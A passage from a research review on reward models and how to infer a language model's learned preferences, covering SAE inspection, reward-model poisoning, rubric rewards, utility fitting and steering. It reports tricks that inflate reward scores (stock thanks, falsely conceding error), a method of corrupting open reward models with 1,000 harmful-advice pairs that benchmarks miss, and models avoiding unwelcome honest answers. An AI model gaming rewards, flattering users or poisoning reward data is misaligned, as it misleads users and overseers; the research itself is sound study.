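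One feature was active on "I don't know" and lowered the score. Removing it raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text. Some raised it for thanks followed by "No problem!", or for conceding that the user was right. Riggs then wrote answers to exploit these features. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did having the assistant falsely say that it was wrong and the user was right. A developer would want to know about these tendencies before training a chatbot on the scores.

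But the explanation was incomplete. When Riggs removed the features responsible for a trick, the reward usually fell only part of the way back. The pairs came from the 2,000 with the largest reward gaps in a dataset of about 160,000, so features that matter in closer cases could be missing. A reader of the post objected that the features seem very superficial and that a reward model shouldn't penalize web addresses as such. The SAE may have found a fault in the reward model, or it may have missed subtler features that matter more.

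### How a thousand pairs can corrupt a reward model

These studies examined reward models as released. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, asked how easily someone could corrupt one. Developers often download open reward models to train other systems, so a corrupted one could do damage in many places.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Starting from this result, Puri and Prakash tried something similar on two strong open reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. They trained each further on 1,000 pairs of answers to either medical or financial questions, with the labels favouring harmful advice. In one pair, written for a parent whose two-year-old has had a first seizure, the answer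 labelled as better is that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the other is to have the child seen that day.

Several precautions made it hard for the reward models to learn something other than a preference for harm. The language model that wrote the pairs produced the sound and harmful answers in separate passes, so that they wouldn't read as deliberate opposites, and kept their length and hedging similar. The harmful advice was to do something in half the cases and to neglect something in the rest. The users expressed no opinions, so the reward models couldn't learn to favor agreement with them. A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, which covered eight domains from law to sports.

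Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs, both with DPO and with supervised training on the harmful answers alone. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the harmful answer ranked higher.

| Model and training | Before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Llama | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Reward model built on Qwen | 0% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
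| Llama, DPO | 24.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama, supervised | 24.8% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen, DPO | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Qwen, supervised | 22.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |

Most of the test domains had nothing to do with the training pairs, so the reward models had learned a broad preference for harmful advice. Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. This is less certain, because the two kinds of model need different measures. Answers are ranked by score in a reward model and by average log-probability per token in a language model. A language model's probabilities depend on a lot besides the training pairs, such as how ordinary the wording is. DPO only changes these probabilities relative to the starting model, so measuring that change would be fairer.

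As a control, they trained the reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The Llama reward model then preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs, so further training on medical pairs didn't by itself reverse the preference. The control is flawed because the politer answers were also 29% longer on average and less specific, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the other answers did. The harmful answers in the test also tended to be more reassuring, which may explain part of the 9.5%.

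The control also helped to show how the reversal works. The weighted sum that gives a reward model its score equals

length of the weights × length of the activations × cosine of the angle between them

In the Llama reward model, the lengths hardly change during the extra training, so the angle determines the score. Before that training, activations for sound answers averaged 77.9° from the weights and those for harmful answers 92.8°, giving rewards of about +30 and −7. After the medical training, both were close to 90°, but harmful answers were about one degree nearer to the weights, which put them ahead by 2.6 points. Training on politeness brought the two groups almost as close together but left the sound answers ahead. Narrow training of either kind removed most of the model's safety margin, and the content of the training pairs determined which group scored higher. It is still unclear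 whether the margin has to shrink before the preference can reverse, since Llama's preferences also reversed under DPO without such shrinking.

An ordinary quality check would probably not catch the corruption. The Llama reward model's overall score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after the financial training and 78.5 after the medical training, still above the uncorrupted Qwen model's 77.9. Its safety score fell by 6.6 and 11 points respectively, so it still preferred the safe answer for most plainly harmful requests. It had learned a narrower preference for bad advice that sounds sensible, which someone would have to test for specifically. Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy on the corrupted scores, so it is unknown how much of the preference a chatbot would pick up.

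### A reward built from SAE features

Inspection finds only what the chosen prompts and features happen to bring out. An alternative is to build the reward from parts that already have names. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, do this with a design called SARM. They first train an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the last token of each sentence, where the model tends to collect information about the sentence as a whole. Then they throw away the layers above, attach the SAE in their place and compute the reward directly from its features:

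reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … 

Each z is the strength of a feature, and each w is a weight learned from ordinary preference pairs. SARM's reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model has described, whereas an ordinary reward model uses a weighted sum of unnamed activations.

Many of the weights look sensible. A feature for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. But the feature names are imprecise. A feature labelled "ethical considerations" is active on a warning about asking for sensitive information by email, but also on a stock offer to answer further questions. The layers below the SAE also keep changing during preference training while the SAE stays fixed, so a feature may come to represent something different from what it did when the SAE was trained. Zhang and colleagues name the features after preference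 training, which helps, but a name chosen from a few examples can still miss what that training added.

To test whether they could control the reward model, they picked the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for good answers to safety questions rose. Other rewards hardly moved, including those for bad answers to the same questions. Some of this follows from the design, since changing a weight can't affect an answer on which the feature is inactive. The test also showed that this feature was mostly active where it should be. It measured only the scores, not the behaviour of a policy trained on them.

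Making SARM readable didn't reduce its accuracy. Its best version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model from the developer of its training data. Replacing the SAE with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the pretrained features helped. Reward models have improved since then. The uncorrupted Llama model that Puri and Prakash used scored 83.8, but its developers trained it on 26 million pairs, compared with about 80,000 for SARM.

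### A reward built from written criteria

The parts of a reward model can also be plain sentences. Dongyoung Go and colleagues proposed compositional preference models in 2023. In these, a language model scores each answer on a short list of qualities, and a simple regression on human preferences finds how much weight each score gets. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. One item measures how far an answer gives way to a clever argument for crossing an absolute limit, from 0 for holding firm to 2 for treating the argument as potentially decisive.

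Each item should describe one behaviour, and a higher score should always mean more of it. A first draft included an item for political balance, which couldn't distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither. The team replaced it with separate items for liberal and conservative argument. Sycophancy needed different grading, because praise may be deserved. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the model and checks whether the judgement has changed.

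Most of the 329 behaviours rarely came up in the experiments, so the team kept only the 89 whose scores varied enough to be informative or that they planned to adjust. Three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored a set of candidate answers on these 89 behaviours. Each model also read the whole constitution and ranked the same answers by how well they followed it. The team then looked for weights that would reproduce the ranking from the behaviour scores. They assumed that the probability of choosing an answer next in the ranking is proportional to the exponential of its reward, which for two answers is the Bradley–Terry formula.

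With the weights known, one can change them. For political lean, the new reward is

fitted reward + (λ / 2) × s × (conservative score − liberal score)

where λ is the strength of the change and s is the usual spread of the fitted reward, which keeps λ comparable between models. If s is 2 and λ is 1, one more level of conservative argument adds a point, and one more level of liberal argument subtracts a point. All the other weights stay as they were.

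For each training prompt, Gaebler and colleagues first prompted for a varied set of candidates, for example by asking for one piece of feedback to justify each rating from 1 to 5. They then picked the candidate with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it. Because this training is off-policy, the policy has no chance to search for answers that score well for the wrong reasons, a chance it would have under reinforcement learning.

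### What changing the weights did

The political test used 2,000 questions on 25 topics. Seven of the topics, including abortion, guns and climate, never appeared in training. Raising λ made all three models more conservative and lowering it made them more liberal, including on the seven excluded topics. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range the team found among existing models.

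To increase helpfulness, the team raised the weights on four items, such as engaging with the user's final goals, and left the items about harm unchanged. The models became more helpful but also more harmful. This conflict was likely because the team had chosen prompts for which the more helpful of two answers was the less safe one. They showed that a developer can adjust this trade-off by changing a number, without collecting new preferences. The political and helpfulness adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weight had little effect on harmfulness, but rewarding helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially Gemma.

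The readable weights also revealed that the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. With a conventional reward model, someone would have had to suspect this and design a test for it. The team then added a penalty for sycophancy. To measure its effect, they asked each trained model to rate the same text when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it, and took the average difference between the ratings. The penalty substantially reduced this difference in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to written arguments.

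In the last experiment, the model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The team planted a bias by changing more and more labels until, at the extreme, every label favoured the stereotypical choice. Policies trained on conventional reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations. Policies trained on the rubric's reward changed little. One rubric item records whether the model treats people differently because of their gender, but no item records which gender benefits, so the rubric cannot directly represent a preference for stereotypes.

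The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conventional reward models. Gaebler and colleagues trained those models further on 400 job comparisons, all subject to the bias. They fitted the rubric's weights to 200 of these comparisons, along with hundreds of unbiased rankings about politics, harm and feedback, which may have diluted the bias. A conventional model given the same mixture might have learned less of the bias. The rubric's protection also depends on what its items can express, so it would have been equally unable to learn a good preference that no item described.

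### Inspecting a reward or designing one

Both approaches can miss problems. Exhaustive scoring found a bias against words for minorities without anyone looking for it, but it covered only one-word answers. Puri and Prakash needed the right test pairs to expose a preference that the benchmark missed. A rubric makes its contents easy to check, but Gaebler and colleagues warn that any behaviour missing from it is outside direct control, and training may push the policy towards that behaviour if it correlates with high scores. The two approaches can be combined, and testing SARM on every token in its vocabulary would take little compute. Doing the same for a rubric of 89 items would take about 23 million gradings with Gemma's vocabulary, roughly ten times as many as the whole study needed for that model.

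A readable reward is also readable only in its last step. In SARM, a network that nobody has fully explained computes the strength of each feature. In the rubric, a language model assigns each score. The same model graded the answers, ranked them and learned from the result, so its biases could enter at every stage. Gemma's reward for sycophancy is probably an example. The weights show how much sycophancy counts, but someone still has to check that the grader recognizes it.

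### From the reward to the policy

Knowing the reward isn't enough to predict what a policy trained on it will prefer. Under RLHF, the starting model's tendencies remain wherever the reward doesn't oppose them. In Gaebler and colleagues' method, the reward reveals even less about the policy, because the policy learns only from the winning answers. An answer that wins by 0.1 points is treated the same in training as one that wins by 10. Many different sets of reward weights would lead to the same winners and the same policy, so the policy can't have learned the weights.

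Their results do show that the weights predict which way behaviour changes, including on topics left out of training. This is the best evidence so far that a reading of the reward carries over to the policy, since the work on SARM and on corrupted reward models measured only scores. But the political test questions had the same form as the training questions, mostly asking for the model's opinion of a public policy. A model could learn to argue for conservative positions when asked for an opinion without favouring conservative outcomes in anything else it does.

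Repeating the first step of the method after training would show whether a model's own choices had moved towards the reward it was trained on. Before training, each model ranked answers, and the team fitted weights to those rankings. The trained model would then rank new answers, this time without being shown the constitution, and the team would fit the weights again. For a fair comparison, the starting model would have to rank the same answers under the same instructions.

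## Inferring a trained model's preferences from its choices

Someone outside the company that trained a model rarely has the preference data or reward model used to train it. They may have the finished model, and sometimes the model it started from. They can then infer the finished model's preferences from how training changed the probabilities of answers, or from what the model picks when offered a choice.

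### The reward implied by a change in probabilities

With both models to hand, one can use the relation behind DPO. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty recovers the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the trained policy and π₀ the starting model. The last term is the constant that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt.

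Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The first probability has grown 1.8-fold, which has a natural logarithm of 0.59. The second has shrunk to a fifth, which has a logarithm of −1.61. The difference is 2.2, and multiplying it by the penalty strength β gives the reward gap, which is 0.22 if β was 0.1 and 2.2 if β was 1. Both combinations produce the same policy, so an outsider who doesn't know β can't distinguish a small reward gap with a weak penalty from one ten times larger with a strong penalty.

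The relative sizes of reward gaps are easier to recover. If the same calculation gives 4.4 for another pair of answers, their reward gap is twice as large, whatever β was. But the two answers in each pair must be to the same prompt, because each prompt has its own unknown constant.

The formula also produces a reward for any two models, even if neither was trained from the other, as in Christian and colleagues' comparison of Gemma and Llama. This reward matches one actually used in training only if the training included a KL penalty and came close to the best possible policy. Comparing a chat model with its pretrained version gives a reward that mixes the effects of instruction training, preference training and any later reinforcement learning. The reward's value on unfamiliar prompts is also uncertain, since Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy generalizes compared with one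 trained on an explicit reward.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Working out a reward from behaviour is an old problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated it mathematically in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They pointed out that a reward of zero for everything always fits, because every behaviour is then equally good. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons.

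The unknown constant for each prompt doesn't affect a new policy trained on the recovered reward, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to know which conversations the model does best in. The DPO relation narrows the range of possible rewards by assuming exactly how training turns rewards into probabilities. Without such an assumption, a model that always gives the polite answer fits any reward that ranks politeness above rudeness, however small or large the difference.

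Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward they already knew. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. To recover the reward, they paired non-toxic text the models wrote after this training with toxic text they wrote before it, and trained a single layer on top of a frozen language model to score the non-toxic text higher.

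The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with a reported accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, though the error rates in the paper's appendix imply about 75% and 85% on the test set. The larger model's recovered reward was a decent toxicity detector, but it did not closely match the true reward used in training. The two rewards classified only 72% of test sentences the same way, and where they differed, the recovered reward was correct slightly more often.

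The choice of pairs probably explains much of this. Joselowitz and colleagues selected the text by toxicity, so the layer could learn about toxicity from the selection. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which quality to select for. But the results also depended on what the training had achieved. After a failed run that barely reduced toxicity, the reward recovered from the smaller model classed every test sentence as non-toxic.

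The team also trained the models again using the recovered rewards. In the smaller model, the rate of toxic output on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as with the original reward (6.7%). Neither reward had much effect on the larger model. Several of the recovered rewards classified sentences equally well, but some penalized toxic text heavily while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a weakness in an audit because the choice would reflect the developer's preferences instead of the model's.

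### Utilities fitted to forced choices

A different approach ignores the training and asks the model to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025) with 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The team usually asked ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

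They then gave each outcome x a utility, a number for how much the model values it. The utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the trained model should choose x 84% of the time. With variances of 2, the same difference gives only 69%. The Bradley–Terry model has no such variances, so it can't represent an outcome for which the trained model's choices are unusually erratic.

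No set of utilities can reproduce a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random for each pair, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples did, and the fitted utilities predicted new choices better as models grew. When the largest models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

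Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this ratio from fitted curves rather than asking the model for it directly. For each country, they modelled the utility of saving N lives as a × ln N + b, then found how many lives in each country had equal utility. Because utility grows with the logarithm of N, modest differences in utility correspond to large ratios of lives. If two countries have the same a, a utility gap of 2.3a gives a tenfold exchange rate.

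### Retraining a model towards a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They had Llama-3.3-70B play members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data and a randomly assigned political party. Six simulated citizens voted on each question. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer "A" or "B" with probabilities matching the votes, so if four of the six chose A, the target probability for A was 67%. A second term in the loss kept the model's activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

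The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its answers about US policies became less politically one-sided. The experiment thus went from inferring a model's preferences to changing them and inferring them again. But the new questions were new pairings of mostly familiar outcomes. With 373 outcomes and about 10,200 training questions, each outcome would have appeared in about 55 of them. The training also used the same kind of question as the test, so the model may have learned how to answer such questions without changing much else. In free-form answers, it named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards.

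The team used the fitted utilities to identify the bias and check whether it had shrunk, but the training used only the votes. The experiment doesn't compare this method with training on preferred answers to ordinary political questions, which might have reduced the bias just as well.

### How the question affects the answer

A model's apparent preferences can change when it is allowed not to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with GPT-4o, using a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without that option, it favoured some countries again. In a separate test on five leading models, reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey often changed the results by more than the typical difference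 between countries.

Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to pick "A" whichever order the options are in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick "B". Averaging over the two orders turns these picks into a tie, so the results can reflect indifference even when the prompt forces a choice. The utilities they estimated predicted new choices better after this averaging. They also got similar utilities from GPT-4o in seven languages, and when they relabeled the options or reworded the questions.

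All of those variations still forced a choice, though. The two sets of results are compatible if GPT-4o has a slight but repeatable leaning that appears only when it has to choose. Its neutral answers aren't necessarily more revealing, since a developer would probably want a chatbot to say that all lives have equal value. Neither format shows how the model would behave if someone put it in charge of distributing aid.

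Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that neutral options also affect how well a model's stated preferences match its choices. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then ranked the same values by what the models chose in 3,000 written dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because the team discarded those answers and kept only the firmer preferences. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, and some made so few choices that any ranking was unreliable.

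### Choices with consequences

One response is to have models start on the task they choose, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did with 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. The models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

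Wang and colleagues suggest that this avoidance is a hidden form of the sycophancy that RLHF can cause. This is a guess, because they had no pretrained versions of the models to compare and couldn't tell which stage of training was responsible. The models themselves also labelled the questions and disagreed moderately about the labels, so the cause could be something else that such questions have in common. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. For occupational tasks, however, this trend became weak and statistically insignificant once the team excluded models that strongly favoured the first or the second option.

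Another response is to infer preferences from practical decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models medical cases and let them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. A decision alone doesn't reveal how a model weighs the possible errors, because it also depends on how likely the model thinks the illness is. If p is that probability, diagnosing the illness is better than ruling it out when

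cost of a missed illness / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p) / p

A model that diagnoses an illness to which it assigns a 20% probability must be weighting a missed illness more than four times as heavily as a false alarm. At a probability of 50%, the same diagnosis implies only that it weights a missed illness more heavily. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for the probability separately and then fitted the weights. As with the DPO reward, they could recover only the ratios between the weights, not their absolute size.

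They also asked the models to state their costs. The stated costs of GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, accounted for 24% of its decisions, while the fitted costs accounted for 82%. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were much closer, at 55% and 61%. The fitted costs had an advantage because the team chose them to match those same decisions, and some models deferred so often that their decisions were easy to predict. Even so, a model's description of its own priorities was a poor substitute for observing its decisions.

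The inferred preferences also changed with the prompt. When the prompt included a probability for the illness, models deferred less, as if they had become more averse to deferring. That information should have changed only their beliefs.

### Choices that predict only other choices

A preference matters for safety mainly if it affects what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. A panel of other models compared the results without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

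Work done for an outcome the models ranked highly beat work done for one they ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The tasks left room for improvement, since urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, however, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause, so they did not ignore the stakes altogether. The most likely explanation is that the models are trained to do good work for any acceptable purpose. Their rankings may still affect what they choose to do, even if they don't affect effort.

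*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then uses them to predict the results of economic games. It compares the predictions with results from the final round only, where planning for later rounds can't explain a difference. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently for how much money the model itself ended up with.

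### What a look inside could add

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model's preferences are easier to inspect than a person's, because researchers can observe the whole computation that leads from the options to the choice. Most simply, they can measure preferences more precisely. Just before a model answers "A" or "B", it computes a raw score, or logit, for each, and the difference between the two logits gives the exact odds of the two answers. Sampling ten answers is much less informative, because a model that picks A with 95% probability has about a 60% chance of picking it all ten times, which would make it look the same as a model that never picks B.

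Logits still describe a model's choice but not the reason for it. A model might avoid a question because an honest answer would be unwelcome, because the topic is relationships, or because the question comes second. Researchers can vary these factors one at a time, but only the factors they have thought of. Activations might show which factors the model represents, and intervening on them might show which one changes its choice. Activations might also help separate beliefs from preferences without relying on the probability the model reports.

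There is some evidence that a model's preferences are represented in its activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma-3-27B that predicts which task the model will choose. Steering along that direction changes the choice.

Inspecting a model's internals won't remove every ambiguity about its preferences. Two training runs with different values of β, the KL penalty's coefficient, can produce identical weights, so inspecting the weights cannot reveal which value was used. A probe trained on forced choices may also reproduce their faults, including any preference that appears only because the prompt gives the model no way to decline.

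## Finding learned preferences in a model's activations

Suppose a model usually picks mathematics problems over poems when offered both. Researchers could look for three kinds of evidence that its activations represent this preference. They could train a probe on the activations to predict the model's choices, change the activations to see whether the choices change, or use the activations to predict what the model will do in situations unlike those where they found the representation.

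Predicting the choices is the weakest evidence, because the probe might only detect that a task is about mathematics, which the model happens to choose. Changing the choices shows that the activations affect them. Hewitt's directions showed that this does not prove the activations have only one meaning. Predictions in new situations are the hardest to obtain and the most useful, because a developer mainly wants to know about behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

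The direction that predicts a concept best is usually not the one that steers best, according to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026). Steering typically uses the line between two averages, such as the average activations for liked and disliked tasks. A probe gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each group. Suppose the averages differ by 2 on each of two coordinates, which vary independently within each group with variances of 1 and 4. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 0.5, while the line between the averages weights both coordinates equally. The two directions are about 31° apart, so a study that uses one direction for both prediction and steering may underestimate how well the activations can be used to predict or steer.

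### Feedback absorbed in training

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried to measure how accurately a model had learned the feedback used to train it. They needed to know the feedback's true values, so they took the reward from a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They used this reward to train three small language models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone.

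They then trained SAEs on the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most and tried to recover the ratings from the features. To do this, they wrote sets of three sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the model's implied reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between the activations for "awful" and "okay" as its implied penalty for "awful". If the distances were 3 and 4, the labels would be +3 and −4 before rescaling. They trained a probe to predict these labels from the features and compared its predictions with the human ratings.

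The probe's ranking of the words hardly matched the true one. Kendall's τ was 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09 for the three models, and even 0.09 means the probe ordered only about 55% of word pairs correctly. It got the sign right much more often, for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. (These results seem compatible only if nearly all the words used for τ had the same sign.) But the researchers supplied the sign when they made the labels, and any language model has to distinguish praise from criticism, so only the distances could show what the training had added. Even a large distance may mean only that two words appear in different contexts.

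The probes did far better at a coarser task, classifying texts as rewarded or penalized. Marks and colleagues used DPO to train four models to be helpful and harmless and, separately, to be toxic, and the probes were at least 99.8% accurate. However, a language model had rewritten these texts to be clearly better or worse, so the same probes might have done as well on the models before DPO. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the probes found something learned from feedback. For the word ratings, the team's baseline was a regression with random weights, which tests the probe but not the effect of training.

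The researchers also tested whether the models use the features by removing those that GPT-4 identified as related to the task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. Either the removed features contribute little to the behaviour or other features can produce it without them.

A deeper difficulty is that a mismatch between the probe and the true feedback could mean either that the model learned the feedback badly or that the probe decoded it badly. The errors were larger for words that the trained model rarely writes, which Marks and colleagues take as a sign that the model never learned their values. But a probe might also do worse on rare words even if the model had learned their values.

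### Where preference training changes a model

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) used activation patching to look for the layers responsible for preferences. Chaudhury ran the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of it on the same text, copied one layer's activations from the tuned model into the pretrained one, and let the pretrained model finish the computation. The texts were 80 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of the 16 layers, Chaudhury measured how much patching raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

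The gains were concentrated in the middle layers. Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to try to predict the gain from how far tuning had moved each layer's activations. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient. In another test, four directions from layer 9 reproduced almost the whole gain. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning works through a few directions in the middle of the network.

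The evidence for such a precise location is thin. Each layer adds to a running total, so patching layer 8 also brings in changes that tuning made in earlier layers. LASSO tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and drop the rest, and neighbouring layers are closely related. The coefficient for layer 8 is also negative (−0.18), meaning that pairs with larger changes there had smaller gains. Chaudhury reports in one place that the four directions account for about 15% of the variation in the activations, and in another that they account for 98.6%. The higher figure would make the result almost inevitable, so it is striking only if the lower one is correct.

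The comparison doesn't isolate preference training either, because the two models differ in everything Meta did after pretraining. Chaudhury calls this supervised fine-tuning in the text but DPO in a figure. Results from one pair of small models and 80 comparisons can suggest where to look in a larger model, but they aren't enough to conclude that learned preferences generally sit in the middle layers.

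A broader comparison suggests that where learned preferences are found depends on the model and the training method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained each of three models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using six preference methods. At every layer, they trained a probe to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one. The probes worked best in the early-middle or middle-late layers, and no single layer was best in all the models.

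The probes worked better after training with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and worse after DPO in two of the three models. Sinha and colleagues say that DPO degraded the models' understanding of preferences, but their evidence doesn't establish this. DPO may instead have moved the information into a form that a simple probe can't use. On a test of chat quality, the Llama model's score rose from 6.33 to 6.45 after DPO and fell to 6.31 after KTO. These differences are too small to establish which model is better, but they don't suggest that models behave worse when their preferences are harder to read.

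If this holds up in larger models, anyone combining preference training with interpretability has a new reason to choose one training method over another. Two methods might produce equally good answers but differ in how easy the learned preferences are to read in the activations. Sinha and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so it is still unknown which of the changes affect behaviour.

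### Features that change a model's choices

Showing that a feature affects a model's choices requires changing the feature and observing what the model chooses. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, without claiming that the model feels anything. They had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave them one direction, or vector, per emotion.

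To connect the vectors with choices, the researchers gave the model every pair from a list of 64 activities and asked which it would prefer. The activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The researchers summarized the answers as Elo scores, which come from chess and amount to Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. Then they measured how active each vector was on the words describing each activity. The correlation with the Elo scores was 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector.

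Next they added an emotion vector to the model's activations on the words for half the activities and repeated the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after the "blissful" change and about 15% after the "hostile" one. They tested 35 emotions, and the vectors that had correlated most strongly with the original scores tended to have the largest effects (r = 0.85). We wouldn't expect the effects of an arbitrary disturbance to match the correlations so closely.

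This evidence about learned preferences has two limits. First, the model only states which activity it would prefer and never has to do it. Second, the preferences seem to mostly predate the assistant training, since the pretrained model had similar ones, except that the finished model liked misaligned and unsafe activities less. A feature that controls a choice therefore isn't necessarily one that preference training created, and checking whether it is requires a comparison with the pretrained model.

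Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to a model's choices among 6,000 tasks, then trained a probe to predict each task's utility from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When they left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe on embeddings from a separate text model predicted the utilities less well, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain these correlations.

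They then added the probe's direction to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from the activations on the words of the other. With a change 6% as large as the activations, Gemma picked the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it picked that same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's architecture sends each token through only some parts of the network. The mismatch between the best directions for probing and for steering could also play a role. Even in Gemma, the probe predicted best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23.

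### When the situation changes

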